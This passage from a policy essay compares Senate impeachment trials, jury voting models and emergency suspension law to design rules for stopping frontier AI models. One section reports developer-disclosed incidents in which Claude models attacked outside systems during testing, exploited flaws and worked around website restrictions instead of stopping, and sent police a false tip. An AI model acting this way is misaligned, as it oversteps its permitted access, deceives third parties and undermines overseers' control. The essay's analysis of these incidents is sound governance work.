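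Experts on an AI panel might have no party loyalties but still rely on the same evidence. Suppose all nine read the same technical report, which misleads every reader in one case out of ten. In the other cases they judge independently, and well enough that each is still right 70 percent of the time overall. Under the two-thirds rule, the panel would stop about 79 percent of dangerous systems, a slight improvement, but it would also stop more than 10 percent of safe ones, four times as many as before. An accusing panel that had read the same report would hardly help. The two panels together would still stop about 10 percent of safe systems, compared with the 0.25 percent in the table.

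Requiring unanimity would not fix this, because a misleading report fools everyone at once. In this example all nine members would vote to stop about 10 percent of safe systems but only about 9 percent of dangerous ones, since independent experts rarely all agree. A unanimous vote would therefore be slightly better evidence of a bad report than of a dangerous system. *When Consensus Acquits* makes a related argument about judges, showing that the usual rule, under which more votes to convict always mean stronger evidence of guilt, assumes the judges are independent. If an outsider might have corrupted all of them, a verdict with some dissent can be more trustworthy than a unanimous one. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict.

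The European Union's scientific panel on AI has this problem. The Commission filled all 60 of the panel's seats in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If each member were right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority would be right about 99.9 percent of the time. But under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), when the Commission demands information from a company on the panel's behalf, only the member leading the task and its contributors, normally up to two, may see it. This protects trade secrets, but the other members may then have to vote on an alert using three colleagues' account of the evidence, so the panel's 60 votes could be little more reliable than three.

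A panel that relied on one safety test would have the same problem if the model recognized the test. Adding members would not help. Giving them evidence from different sources and having each record a judgment before discussion would help more.

### When members vote strategically

The arithmetic also assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests, but a member who considers when their vote matters may vote differently. If a jury must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others have voted to convict. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, the political economist Timothy Feddersen explains that a juror who trusts the others' information might therefore vote to convict despite privately believing the defendant is innocent.

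This temptation would be strong on the nine-member panel. Suppose the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before anyone looks at the evidence. If eight members vote honestly to stop it and the ninth has evidence that it is safe, the odds are still about 377 to 1 that it is dangerous. It seems the ninth member should vote to stop it too. But if all nine reason this way, their votes no longer reflect their own evidence.

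In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out what happens when every juror takes this into account. They found that requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both kinds of error, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. The table applies their model to the nine-member panel, assuming that members want to stop a system whenever it is more likely to be dangerous than safe.

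| Votes needed to stop | Honest voting: dangerous stopped | Honest voting: safe stopped | Strategic voting: dangerous stopped | Strategic voting: safe stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% | 80% | 7% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% | 52% | 20% |

When members vote strategically, a unanimity rule is more likely than a simple majority both to stop a safe system and to leave an unsafe one running. Under unanimity, about three-quarters of the members whose own evidence is reassuring still vote to stop the system.

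The effect is much weaker at two-thirds. A member's vote matters only when the other eight have split five to three in favor of stopping, which leaves more doubt about whether the system should be stopped. About one in ten members with reassuring evidence votes to stop it anyway. The two-thirds rule still protects safe systems better than a simple majority does, but by a smaller margin than if everyone voted honestly. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a very large jury keeps making mistakes only under unanimity. Under a two-thirds rule, as the jury grows, strategic members make up for the high threshold by voting to convict more readily.

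Real panels also discuss the evidence, which the model does not allow. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added discussion among jurors and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. It found that honest voting often becomes reasonable again and that unanimity can work well. An AI panel would certainly discuss its evidence, so the honest-voting figures may be closer to the truth for members who want the same thing. But members with opposed interests would have reason to mislead one another.

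Senators have a different reason to vote strategically. According to Kalt, some Republicans who voted to convict Andrew Johnson would apparently have voted to acquit if their votes had been needed. They let a few colleagues take the blame for saving him. A company or a president with influence over panel members' careers could create similar incentives, and a published vote would then be a poor record of what the members believed.

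### Which AI decisions need a high threshold

The right vote threshold, like the right standard of proof, depends mainly on what a mistake would cost. The next table reuses the invented figures from the discussion of that standard: a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, a $5 billion loss if a dangerous model keeps running, a $200 million loss from suspending a safe model, and a $10 billion loss from withdrawing one. It assumes that panel members vote independently and honestly, and that a model they do not stop is in service.

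| Rule | Average cost of errors, suspension | Average cost of errors, withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 to stop | $67 million | $939 million |
| 6 of 9 to stop | $140 million | $363 million |
| Accusing panel, then 6 of 9 to stop | $172 million | $194 million |
| Stop unless 6 of 9 vote that the model is safe | $61 million | $2.4 billion |

The arrangement closest to impeachment is the best of the four for permanent withdrawal and the worst for suspension. For suspension, reversing the default does slightly better than a simple majority. The ranking depends on how much harm each kind of error is assumed to cause, but a high threshold generally suits a decision that is harmful to get wrong and hard to reverse. It is a poor choice for an emergency halt of a few days, where waiting for a sixth vote could do far more harm than an unnecessary interruption.

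A high threshold also makes sense when the deciders might want to punish a company for political reasons, since a hostile majority of five could not act alone. But if stopping a model takes six votes, a company that wins over four members can keep a dangerous one running. If a model instead needs six votes to run, four members can keep a competitor's safe model offline. Under either rule, it is still necessary to choose members who have no stake in the result.

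Steps that do not stop a system can have lower thresholds. On the EU's panel, a request for information from a company needs the support of a third of the members, while a formal alert to the AI Office needs a majority of all members. With 60 experts on the panel, the request needs 20 votes and the alert needs 31. The lower threshold for requests makes sense because an unnecessary request does less harm than an unnecessary alert.

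Lawmakers should be careful about combining a high vote threshold with a demanding standard of proof. Suppose the nine members require such strong evidence that each recognizes only half of dangerous systems but wrongly condemns just 10 percent of safe ones. By simple majority, they would stop half of the dangerous systems and fewer than one safe system in a thousand. Requiring six votes would protect a few more safe systems but stop only about a quarter of the dangerous ones.

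## Acquittals despite admitted lapses

The Senate has acquitted officials even when the main facts were hardly in dispute. Senators may agree about what an official did but think it too minor for removal, or doubt that the Senate has the power to judge it. Officials responsible for AI models are likely to see many cases where the facts are largely undisputed, because developers now publish accounts of their own models' misbehavior.

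### The trial of Charles Swayne

Charles Swayne was a federal trial judge in northern Florida. In 1903 the state legislature asked Congress to investigate him, calling him corrupt, incompetent and constantly absent. The House impeached him in December 1904 and approved twelve articles the next month, which *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 3*, a compilation of House precedents, reprints. They covered four subjects:

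- **Expenses.** A judge who held court outside his district could claim reasonable expenses of up to $10 a day. Swayne certified exactly $10 a day for three stays in Texas, $950 in all, and the House alleged that he had spent less.
- **A railroad car.** In 1893 Swayne, his family and friends traveled in a car belonging to a railroad in receivership. He had appointed the receiver, who paid for the food and a porter with the railroad's money, and Swayne then approved the accounts.
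- **Residence.** Federal law required judges to live in their districts and called a violation "a high misdemeanor". Congress moved the district's boundary in 1894, leaving Swayne's home in St. Augustine outside it. The House alleged that he took at least six years to move.
- **Contempt of court.** Swayne had jailed two lawyers for ten days each and another man for sixty days. The House called the sentences unlawful.

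Some later accounts say Swayne's lawyers admitted lapses but called them inadvertent. His formal answer to the Senate conceded less, admitting several of the acts but no wrongdoing. He admitted signing the expense certificates and taking the money, but insisted that the law allowed it. He admitted imposing the contempt sentences but denied malice. He denied living outside the district and taking the railroad car unlawfully, although he testified that the receiver had offered him the car and he had accepted.

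Swayne also argued that the first seven articles, on expenses, the car and residence, described nothing impeachable even if true. Thomas explains in *The Law of Impeachment in the United States* that Swayne's lawyers based this on the theory that Congress could impeach a judge only for bribery or for what he did on the bench. That would explain why they did not raise the same objection to the contempt articles. Thomas rejected the theory, partly because it would let a judge keep his office while in prison for a crime unrelated to his work.

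Members of the House had already disagreed about how serious the charges were. Charles Littlefield and Richard Parker, who sat on the committee that drafted the articles, thought the evidence supported only the expense charges. They considered the residence charge unproved and the contempt sentences deserved. They wrote that using the car was open to criticism but not grave enough for impeachment, and that it had happened more than ten years earlier.

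A third member of the committee, J. N. Gillett, had joined a December report that called the expenses impeachable, but he changed his mind after he learned from Treasury records that most of the judges in five circuits, selected at random, also claimed $10 a day. House investigators had refused to hear such evidence. Gillett doubted that the House would impeach all of those judges, "and if not all, why one?" The House approved the expense articles by only 165 votes to 160.

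The Senate voted on February 27, 1905. With 82 senators voting, conviction required 55 votes, and no article won even a majority.

| Subject | Articles | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses, 1897 | I | 33 | 49 |
| Expenses, 1900–01 and 1903 | II and III | 32 | 50 |
| Railroad car | IV and V | 13 | 69 |
| Residence, 1894 to 1900 | VI | 31 | 51 |
| Residence, 1894 to 1903 | VII | 19 | 63 |
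| Contempt, the two lawyers | VIII to XI | 31 | 51 |
| Contempt, the sixty-day sentence | XII | 35 | 47 |

Thomas thought there was "very little doubt" that Swayne had done some of the things alleged. He wrote that the public believed senators had acquitted Swayne because his offenses were too small. The vote on the railroad car fits that explanation. Swayne did not dispute using the car, yet that charge drew the least support of any, so many senators must have thought his conduct lawful or trivial.

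The votes on residence suggest a different reason for acquittal. Articles VI and VII alleged the same offense over different periods, and at least twelve senators found Swayne guilty of the shorter absence but not the longer one. Since a longer absence is hardly less serious, those senators probably doubted the facts about the later years, when even some of his critics accepted that he lived in the district.

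These are inferences from the pattern of votes, because the Senate's formal judgment gave no reasons. It recorded only that fewer than two-thirds of the senators had found Swayne guilty. He returned to his court and served until he died in 1907.

Thomas thought the defense should have asked the Senate to rule first on whether the charges were impeachable at all. If the Senate had ruled that they were not, it could have skipped the trial, and it would have been clear why Swayne kept his job.

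The argument that an offense falls below the constitutional standard does not always succeed. Judge Robert Archbald sought coal deals from railroads with cases before his court. In a closing argument reprinted in *Cannon's Precedents, Volume 6*, a House manager told the Senate that Archbald's lawyers relied entirely on the claim that his acts were not impeachable because they were not crimes. The Senate removed him in January 1913, voting 68 to 5 to convict him on one article.

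### Donald Trump's two trials

In December 2019 the House impeached President Trump on two articles. The first alleged that he had abused his power by pressing Ukraine's president to announce investigations that could help Trump win reelection, while withholding military aid and a White House meeting. The second charged him with instructing officials to defy House subpoenas. In January 2021, a week before his term ended, the House impeached him again for inciting the attack on the Capitol.

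| Charge | House vote | Senate vote, guilty to not guilty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of power | 230 to 197 | 48 to 52 | February 5, 2020 |
| Obstruction of Congress | 229 to 198 | 47 to 53 | February 5, 2020 |
| Incitement of insurrection | 232 to 197 | 57 to 43 | February 13, 2021 |

Trump admitted no wrongdoing in either impeachment. He called his phone call with Ukraine's president "perfect", and in 2021 his lawyers denied that he had incited anyone. Some of the senators who voted to acquit him conceded that he had done wrong.

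Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, said in January 2020 that the House had proved its central allegation about Ukraine. He called Trump's conduct inappropriate but not impeachable, and he wanted voters to decide what to do about it in that year's election. Alexander voted to acquit, as did Susan Collins of Maine, who said Trump had been wrong to ask a foreign country to investigate a rival. Marco Rubio of Florida assumed only for the sake of argument that the allegations were true, and said a president's conduct could meet the standard for impeachment without removal being good for the country.

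Because Alexander considered the conduct proved but not impeachable, he saw no need for further witnesses, and the Senate voted 51 to 49 against calling any. An AI regulator that decided an incident was too minor to justify stopping a system would likewise have little reason to keep investigating, and the public might never learn how the incident happened.

The second trial began after Trump had left office. The Senate first voted 56 to 44 that it could try a former president. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, voted no and later voted to acquit. Shortly after the verdict he said that Trump was "practically and morally responsible" for provoking the attack. He said he had voted to acquit because the Senate had no power to convict a private citizen, and that the criminal and civil courts could still hold Trump accountable. He did not say whether the House had proved the charge of incitement.

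The Senate had faced this problem in 1876, when Secretary of War William Belknap resigned about two hours before the House impeached him for corruption. According to Thomas, the Senate voted 37 to 29 that it could still try him. All but two of the senators in the minority refused to treat that vote as binding. They voted "not guilty" because they thought the Senate had no authority to try him, whatever he had done, and he was acquitted.

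Richard Burr of North Carolina took the opposite view in 2021. He had voted against holding Trump's trial but then voted to convict, saying the majority had settled whether the Senate had the power to hold it. A House manager had made much the same argument in 1876, pointing out that judges who lose a vote on jurisdiction must still decide the case on its merits.

### Why an acquittal is hard to interpret

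Four reasons for acquittal recur in these trials, and each would mean something different if a regulator used it to justify leaving an AI model running.

| Reason | Example from the Senate | What it would mean for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Not proved | Probably some of the votes on Swayne's residence | The evidence of misbehavior or danger is too weak |
| Proved but not grave enough | Collins in 2020 | The model misbehaved, but not badly enough for a stop |
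| Outside the Senate's power | McConnell in 2021 | The law does not cover this model or this setting |
| Better left to others | Alexander in 2020 | A court, another agency or the developer should act |

A senator can have more than one reason to acquit. Alexander thought Trump's conduct did not meet the bar for impeachment and also wanted voters to judge it. At President Bill Clinton's trial in 1999, one senator said that the House had not proved its case and that the conduct would not have been impeachable even if it had. Arlen Specter tried to separate these reasons when he voted. He answered "not proved, therefore not guilty", borrowing from Scottish law, and the Senate counted his vote with the other votes to acquit.

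Riddick and Dove (1986), in *Procedure and Guidelines for Impeachment Trials in the United States Senate*, note that the Senate has allowed members to file written opinions after the vote. These opinions help historians, but each explains only one senator's vote.

The Senate can acquit even when two-thirds of senators reject each reason for acquittal. Suppose that 40 of 100 senators think the charge is both proved and grave enough for removal, 30 think it is proved but too minor, and 30 think it would be grave enough if proved, but that it has not been proved. If they voted separately on the two questions, senators would find the charge proved by 70 to 30 and grave enough by the same margin, but in a single vote on guilt they would acquit by 60 to 40.

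Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. It complicates Thomas's sensible suggestion of a separate ruling, because voting on separate questions can change the verdict as well as explain it. An AI law that asks a panel for separate findings should therefore specify whether those findings decide the case or members still take a final vote on stopping the model.

Leaving a case to others also works only if they take it up. Voters defeated Trump in 2020, but nobody can tell how much Ukraine influenced them. A federal prosecutor charged him in 2023 over his efforts to overturn that election. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts, and the prosecutor dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election. McConnell was right that the courts had jurisdiction, but no court tried Trump on those charges. A regulator that leaves a dangerous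 model to another agency should at least confirm that the agency has the power to act and intends to do so.

### Misbehavior that developers report themselves

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked outside organizations during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

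Anthropic described the conduct as misaligned, meaning the models had acted against their developer's intentions, but narrow in scope. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic thought similar behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Like Swayne, Anthropic admitted the acts but disputed how serious they were, although it conceded more than he did.

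One of Anthropic's own experiments weakens the defense somewhat. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists the main kinds of behavior: Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach certain public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

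In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The site marked the message as spam. Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Anthropic judged that the incidents were less severe than the earlier attacks and had minimal impact. It notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House, which directed AI companies to secure their systems. The company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), but it did not withdraw the models.

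That response seems reasonable for the tests, because a model that isn't connected to live websites cannot submit forms to them. It does less to address the tendency to work around restrictions. Some of the incidents happened outside any test, during Anthropic's internal use of Claude, and customers also give Claude access to the web. The October incidents therefore make it harder to rely on the summer's reassurance about ordinary use, even though they did less harm.

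### What happens to lapses below the bar

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the October incidents might have no formal consequence. They fell far below the bill's damage threshold, and Claude is not reported to have resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor. The loss-of-control clause comes closer to applying, but it concerns unintended goals, and Claude seems mostly to have pursued its assigned task by means that Anthropic did not intend. The exclusion for testing might also apply to some of the incidents.

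If the Secretary of Homeland Security reviewed these incidents and issued no order, outsiders could not tell which of these points had decided the outcome. The Secretary might have found the conduct minor, which would be somewhat reassuring about Claude, or concluded that the law does not cover tests, which would not show whether Claude is safe. The Secretary could not issue even a mild emergency order for an admitted lapse that falls short of a covered incident.

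A company would have a strong incentive to present the secretary's inaction as clearance. At the White House the day after his first acquittal, Trump held up a newspaper with the headline "Trump acquitted". The headline was accurate, but it omitted that several senators who voted to acquit him had criticized his conduct. Collins had said before the vote that she thought he had learned a lesson from being impeached. The House impeached him again less than a year later, for different conduct.

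How much an acquittal should reassure the public depends on the vote. The nine-member panel described earlier needs six votes to stop a model, and each member is right 70 percent of the time. If there is a 30 percent chance before the vote that the model is dangerous, and the panel announces only that it will not stop the model, the chance falls to about 11 percent. But if the panel also announces that five members voted to stop the model and four did not, the chance rises to 50 percent, and the public should be more worried than before the vote, because a narrow majority of fairly reliable experts thinks the model is dangerous.

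A regulator could avoid most of this confusion by publishing its vote and its reasons whenever it investigates a model and leaves it running. The reasons should cover what the model did, how serious that was, and whether the law allowed the regulator to act.

A provider might also try to avoid a ruling by retiring the model just before the decision, much as Belknap tried to do by resigning. A rule that ended the case there would be a mistake, since the provider's next model may have the same flaw.

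### Whether a high bar encourages honest reporting

A defender of a high bar could reply that it protects the reports that reveal these cases. Anthropic found many of its incidents by searching its own records. If a minor lapse could lead to a shutdown, companies would be less willing to search their records or test thoroughly, and they would describe what they found more vaguely. The companies that searched hardest would also look the most dangerous. Gillett's question about Swayne's expenses applies here, since a regulator that acted only on voluntary reports might punish one company for behavior common across the industry.

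If every leading model works around website restrictions, a regulator has more reason to worry, but stopping only one of them would achieve little. The House investigators refused to hear evidence of what other judges claimed in expenses. An AI regulator should seek the equivalent evidence by running the same tests on competing models before deciding that the problem is specific to one company.

The reply argues persuasively that shutting down models over minor lapses is dangerous, but a high bar protects a company that hides an incident as much as one that reports it, and it doesn't guarantee prompt reports. The two-month delay over the false police tip happened when the model could not have been taken offline for such a lapse under any American statute, though part of the delay was in noticing the incident. Disclosure canAlso harm a company without a formal penalty. Moon (2026) covered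 the October report under the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, which was much harsher than Anthropic's own.

Aviation regulators protect reports more directly. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it within ten days to a confidential program run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it generally waives the fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

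An AI law could copy this by letting a regulator make a public finding about a promptly reported lapse without stopping the model. The regulator could keep a high bar for stopping a model but would need much less evidence to state officially what happened. The limit on repeat violations would need care, because AI companies run far more tasks than any pilot makes flights, and even a careful company will probably have several lapses in five years. It would make more sense to withdraw the protection when a company reports the same kind of lapse again after claiming to have fixed it.

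## Suspension before a final decision

A federal official keeps all the powers of the office after the House impeaches them. An impeached president can still command the armed forces and sign bills, and an impeached judge can still decide cases, until the Senate convicts. Under the same rule, an AI model would keep running until the case against it was decided.

At the Constitutional Convention on September 14, 1787, John Rutledge and Gouverneur Morris proposed suspending impeached officials until the Senate had tried and acquitted them. Madison objected that a single chamber could then vote "a temporary removal" of the president whenever it preferred the person next in line. The delegates rejected the proposal, eight states to three.

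### What waiting costs

The time between impeachment and verdict has varied from weeks to more than a year.

| Official | Impeached | Verdict | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Alcee Hastings | August 1988 | Convicted, October 1989 | Over 14 months |
| Judge John Pickering | March 1803 | Convicted, March 1804 | 12 months |
| Judge G. Thomas Porteous | March 2010 | Convicted, December 2010 | Almost 9 months |
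| Judge Harry Claiborne | July 1986 | Convicted, October 1986 | 11 weeks |
| President Donald Trump (first trial) | December 2019 | Acquitted, February 2020 | 7 weeks |

Delay does not always leave a dangerous official at work. Claiborne was in prison throughout his impeachment and could not have held court, though he still drew his salary. The strongest case against the federal rule is probably Trump's second impeachment, over the attack on the Capitol, because he kept every power of the presidency for the last week of his term.

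A trial judge handles a few hundred cases a year, while a popular hosted model answers millions of requests a day.

### South Korea and Texas suspend first

In South Korea, impeachment itself suspends the official. Two-thirds of the National Assembly's 300 members must vote to impeach a president, and the prime minister then takes over until the Constitutional Court decides the case. At least six justices must agree to remove the president.

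President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers into the Assembly, which voted the declaration down within hours. A first attempt to impeach him failed on December 7 because most of his party boycotted the vote. On December 14 the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, and he lost his powers that evening. The court removed him on April 4, 2025, by 8 to 0. He could not give orders to the army during the 111 days between impeachment and removal, though he could have under the American rule.

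The same procedure suspended officials whom the court later reinstated. Han Duck-soo, the prime minister who replaced Yoon, was acting president for less than two weeks before the Assembly impeached him too, partly for declining to fill vacancies on the Constitutional Court. The vote was 192 to 0, with most of the governing party refusing to take part. The Assembly's speaker ruled that a simple majority of members was enough to impeach a prime minister, though 192 votes would not have been enough to impeach a president. The court reinstated Han 87 days after the vote.

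Texas also suspends impeached officials automatically. Its constitution bars them from performing their duties while the case is pending, and the governor can appoint a temporary replacement. The Texas House impeached Attorney General Ken Paxton on May 27, 2023, by 121 votes to 23, over allegations that he had misused his office to help a political donor. The Senate acquitted him on September 16. Conviction required 21 votes, and no article received more than 14.

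Members of Paxton's own party impeached him, as Neuman points out in *State Executive Impeachment*, so partisan hostility does not easily explain his suspension. Still, Texas kept an elected official from his work for 16 weeks on charges it then failed to prove.

Paxton could return to the same job with the same powers, but a company whose model goes offline for 16 weeks may lose customers who rebuild their products around a competitor's. The public may lose less from suspending a model than from suspending an attorney general, however, because several other companies usually offer something similar.

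### Judge Newman's three years without cases

The 1980 statute on judicial misconduct, which produced the case against Porteous, lets a council of judges stop assigning cases to a federal judge "on a temporary basis for a time certain" but forbids the council to remove the judge from office. The Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026) recounts that Porteous's council used this power three times between 2007 and 2010. By the time the House impeached him, he had been off at least some new cases for more than two years. The judiciary had therefore already reduced the danger of leaving him in office during the slow federal procedure.

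Pauline Newman's case shows that a suspension can last much longer than the word suggests. Newman, who is 99, is a judge on the Federal Circuit, which hears most patent appeals. In 2023 her colleagues began investigating her mental fitness and ordered medical tests, which she refused to take in full. That September they barred her from hearing cases for one year, and the order allowed them to renew the suspension if she kept refusing, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Federal Circuit Announces Suspension of Judge Newman* (2023). They renewed it in September 2024 and August 2025.

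Newman submitted a report from a neurosurgeon who found her able to do the job. Three experts hired by the investigating judges disagreed, and her lawyers had the chance to question them. Nobody has formally found that she is unable to serve. The suspension punishes her refusal to cooperate, so in principle she could end it by taking the tests.

She argued that a suspension renewed every year amounts to removal, which only Congress can carry out. The Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability, which reviews such orders for the federal judiciary, rejected this argument in March 2026. It said that a renewed suspension remains temporary as long as there is a real prospect of resolving the case, and that her colleagues had considered a great deal of new evidence before the second renewal. But it added that it might have decided differently if it had already reviewed and upheld the first renewal.

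That test is sensible, but it is a weak limit because an investigator can almost always describe a case as close to resolution, and evidence can be new without helping to settle the case.

Newman had little more success in the ordinary courts. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the statute blocks certain constitutional challenges to a judicial council, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her case in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid to hear cases again*. In August, Chief Justice John Roberts moved the complaint to the judges of the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta. The transfer became public on October 6.

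The advocacy group Fix the Court had wanted the transfer from the beginning because it believed a judge's closest colleagues should not decide whether she committed misconduct. Its *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024), since updated, counts 28 such transfers since 1980. In October, Law360's *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* still described her as suspended and reported lawyers' concerns about how open the new proceeding would be. Law360's *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions* covered a bill that a House Republican introduced in September because of her case.

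The case took more than three years to reach an outside decision-maker. If the Federal Circuit had transferred it in 2023, the arguments about bias would have been much weaker, and the medical question might be resolved by now.

### When the government may act before a hearing

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually entitles people to a hearing before the government takes their property. Two Supreme Court decisions explain when the hearing can come afterward. In an AI case, the company would invoke these decisions.

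In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of a small bank in Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The next month the FDIC suspended him without a hearing. A statute let it suspend an indicted bank official whose continued service might threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. Mallen could request a hearing, which had to begin within 30 days, and the agency then had up to 60 days to decide.

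In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension because the government had an important interest in acting quickly and the grand jury's indictment gave "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The Court also accepted the possible 90-day wait for a decision. It said that the permissible length of a delay depends on the harm to the suspended person, the government's justification for the delay, and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake.

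The other case involved Richard Homar, a police officer at a state university in Pennsylvania. In August 1992 state police arrested him during a drug raid at a friend's house and charged him with a felony. The university suspended him without pay that day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on September 1, but the university did not hear his side until September 18.

In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Court again ruled unanimously that the university did not need to hold a hearing before suspending Homar. People outside the university had arrested and charged him, which made an arbitrary suspension less likely. But the charges were dismissed on September 1, which removed the main reason to believe the suspension was justified. The justices therefore sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the university had waited too long after that date to give him a hearing.

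In both cases, someone other than the suspending agency had already found reason to believe the accusation. Frontier AI has no grand jury, and a regulator acting on its own reading of a company's logs would have weaker support for its accusation. Evaluators independent of the regulator could supply some of the missing confirmation. If they have reproduced a dangerous behavior, a court should be more willing to let the company's hearing wait until after the suspension.

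*Homar* also suggests that if the evaluators withdraw their finding or the company disproves it, the government should have to justify the suspension again within days, even if the original order has weeks left.

### How regulators ground aircraft and suspend drugs

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that an agency with a broad emergency power may be slow to use it. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the European Union did so on March 12. On March 12 the FAA was still saying that it had no basis for a grounding.

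The FAA reversed itself on March 13. Federal law allows its administrator to issue an order immediately and without notice after concluding that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, cited new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggesting that the two crashes had a common cause. The order prohibited U.S. airlines from flying the plane and anyone else from flying it in U.S. airspace. The agency must promptly start a proceeding about the emergency, and an affected company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review. Boeing did not fight the order and said it had itself recommended the grounding.

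The order had no expiry date, and the FAA lifted it after 20 months. The agency's delay in issuing it was more troubling. In the weeks after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to an analysis that a House committee published in December 2019. The agency warned pilots and waited for Boeing to change the software. It already had the legal power to act on a forecast, so a low statutory threshold does not guarantee that officials will use their power.

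Drug law gives a similar power to a higher official, the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily has to offer the manufacturer a hearing before it withdraws a drug's approval, but the secretary can suspend the approval at once after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer must then receive prompt notice and the chance of an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate the decision to suspend, even to the head of the FDA.

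The FDA's regulation defines an imminent hazard as a significant danger that needs correcting immediately and should not continue while a hearing takes place. Under the regulation, "the occurrence of the final anticipated injury is not essential". The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires a covered incident first.

The classic use of the drug power came in July 1977, when Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. He considered how likely and severe the harm would be during a normal withdrawal process, whether patients could safely switch drugs, whether other measures would work, and how likely the full process was to end in withdrawal. He gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. A federal judge refused to block the suspension, and the FDA permanently withdrew the drug in late 1978.

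The time to switch matters for AI because stopping a system can itself do damage. Perez makes this point about escalators, whose emergency buttons can injure riders by stopping the steps abruptly. A hospital or power company might need a few days to move its work off a model, and a suspension order could allow that time when the danger comes from other uses of the model.

### Two thresholds for an AI model

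A law for frontier models could let the government suspend a model quickly on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to withdraw it, because wrongly withdrawing a model does much more harm than wrongly suspending it. Issuing an order quickly is easier than making sure it does not stay in force just because nobody has reconsidered it. In June 2026, the government issued its order against Anthropic's two models only three days after the company released Fable 5.

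American law already has two good mechanisms for restricting a party before a final decision. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order expires within 14 days. The judge can normally extend it only once, for good cause and by up to another 14 days, unless the restrained party agrees to more. To keep the restriction in place after that, the judge has to issue a preliminary injunction, which requires a hearing for both sides and a fuller record.

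The Twenty-fifth Amendment does something similar for a president who cannot do the job. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can take away the president's powers immediately by signing a declaration. If the president disputes the declaration and they reaffirm it, Congress generally has 21 days to decide. The president's powers return automatically unless two-thirds of each chamber agree that the president is unable to serve. The deadline on the suspension avoids the problem Madison saw in 1787. No vice president has used this procedure against a president's will, so nobody knows how well it would work in that case.

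The following table adapts these rules to a frontier model. The time limits are illustrative.

| Stage | Who decides | What the government must show | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension | The regulator | Specific evidence, confirmed by outside evaluators, of a small but real chance of serious harm | Expires after 14 days |
| Hearing | A judge or an independent board | That the evidence stands up after the company has answered it | Decision within 5 days of the company's request |
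| Extension | The same judge or board | A higher probability of danger, and an investigation likely to settle the matter | 30 days at a time, up to 90 days in all |
| Withdrawal | A court, on a full record | Strong evidence that the model is dangerous and that lesser measures would not be enough | Lasting |

If outside confirmation is impossible in the first hours of an emergency, the regulator could issue the order alone, but the order would lapse after 48 hours unless the evaluators supported it. The evaluators would only need to confirm that the evidence is real and points to a serious danger. They could let the regulator decide whether to stop the model.

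The hearing should be available even though the suspension is short. Two weeks offline could cost a large company hundreds of millions of dollars, and a reviewer can sometimes see within a day that a test was faulty. The government should have to prove its case at this stage, because it knows why it acted and the company may not.

### Repeated renewals

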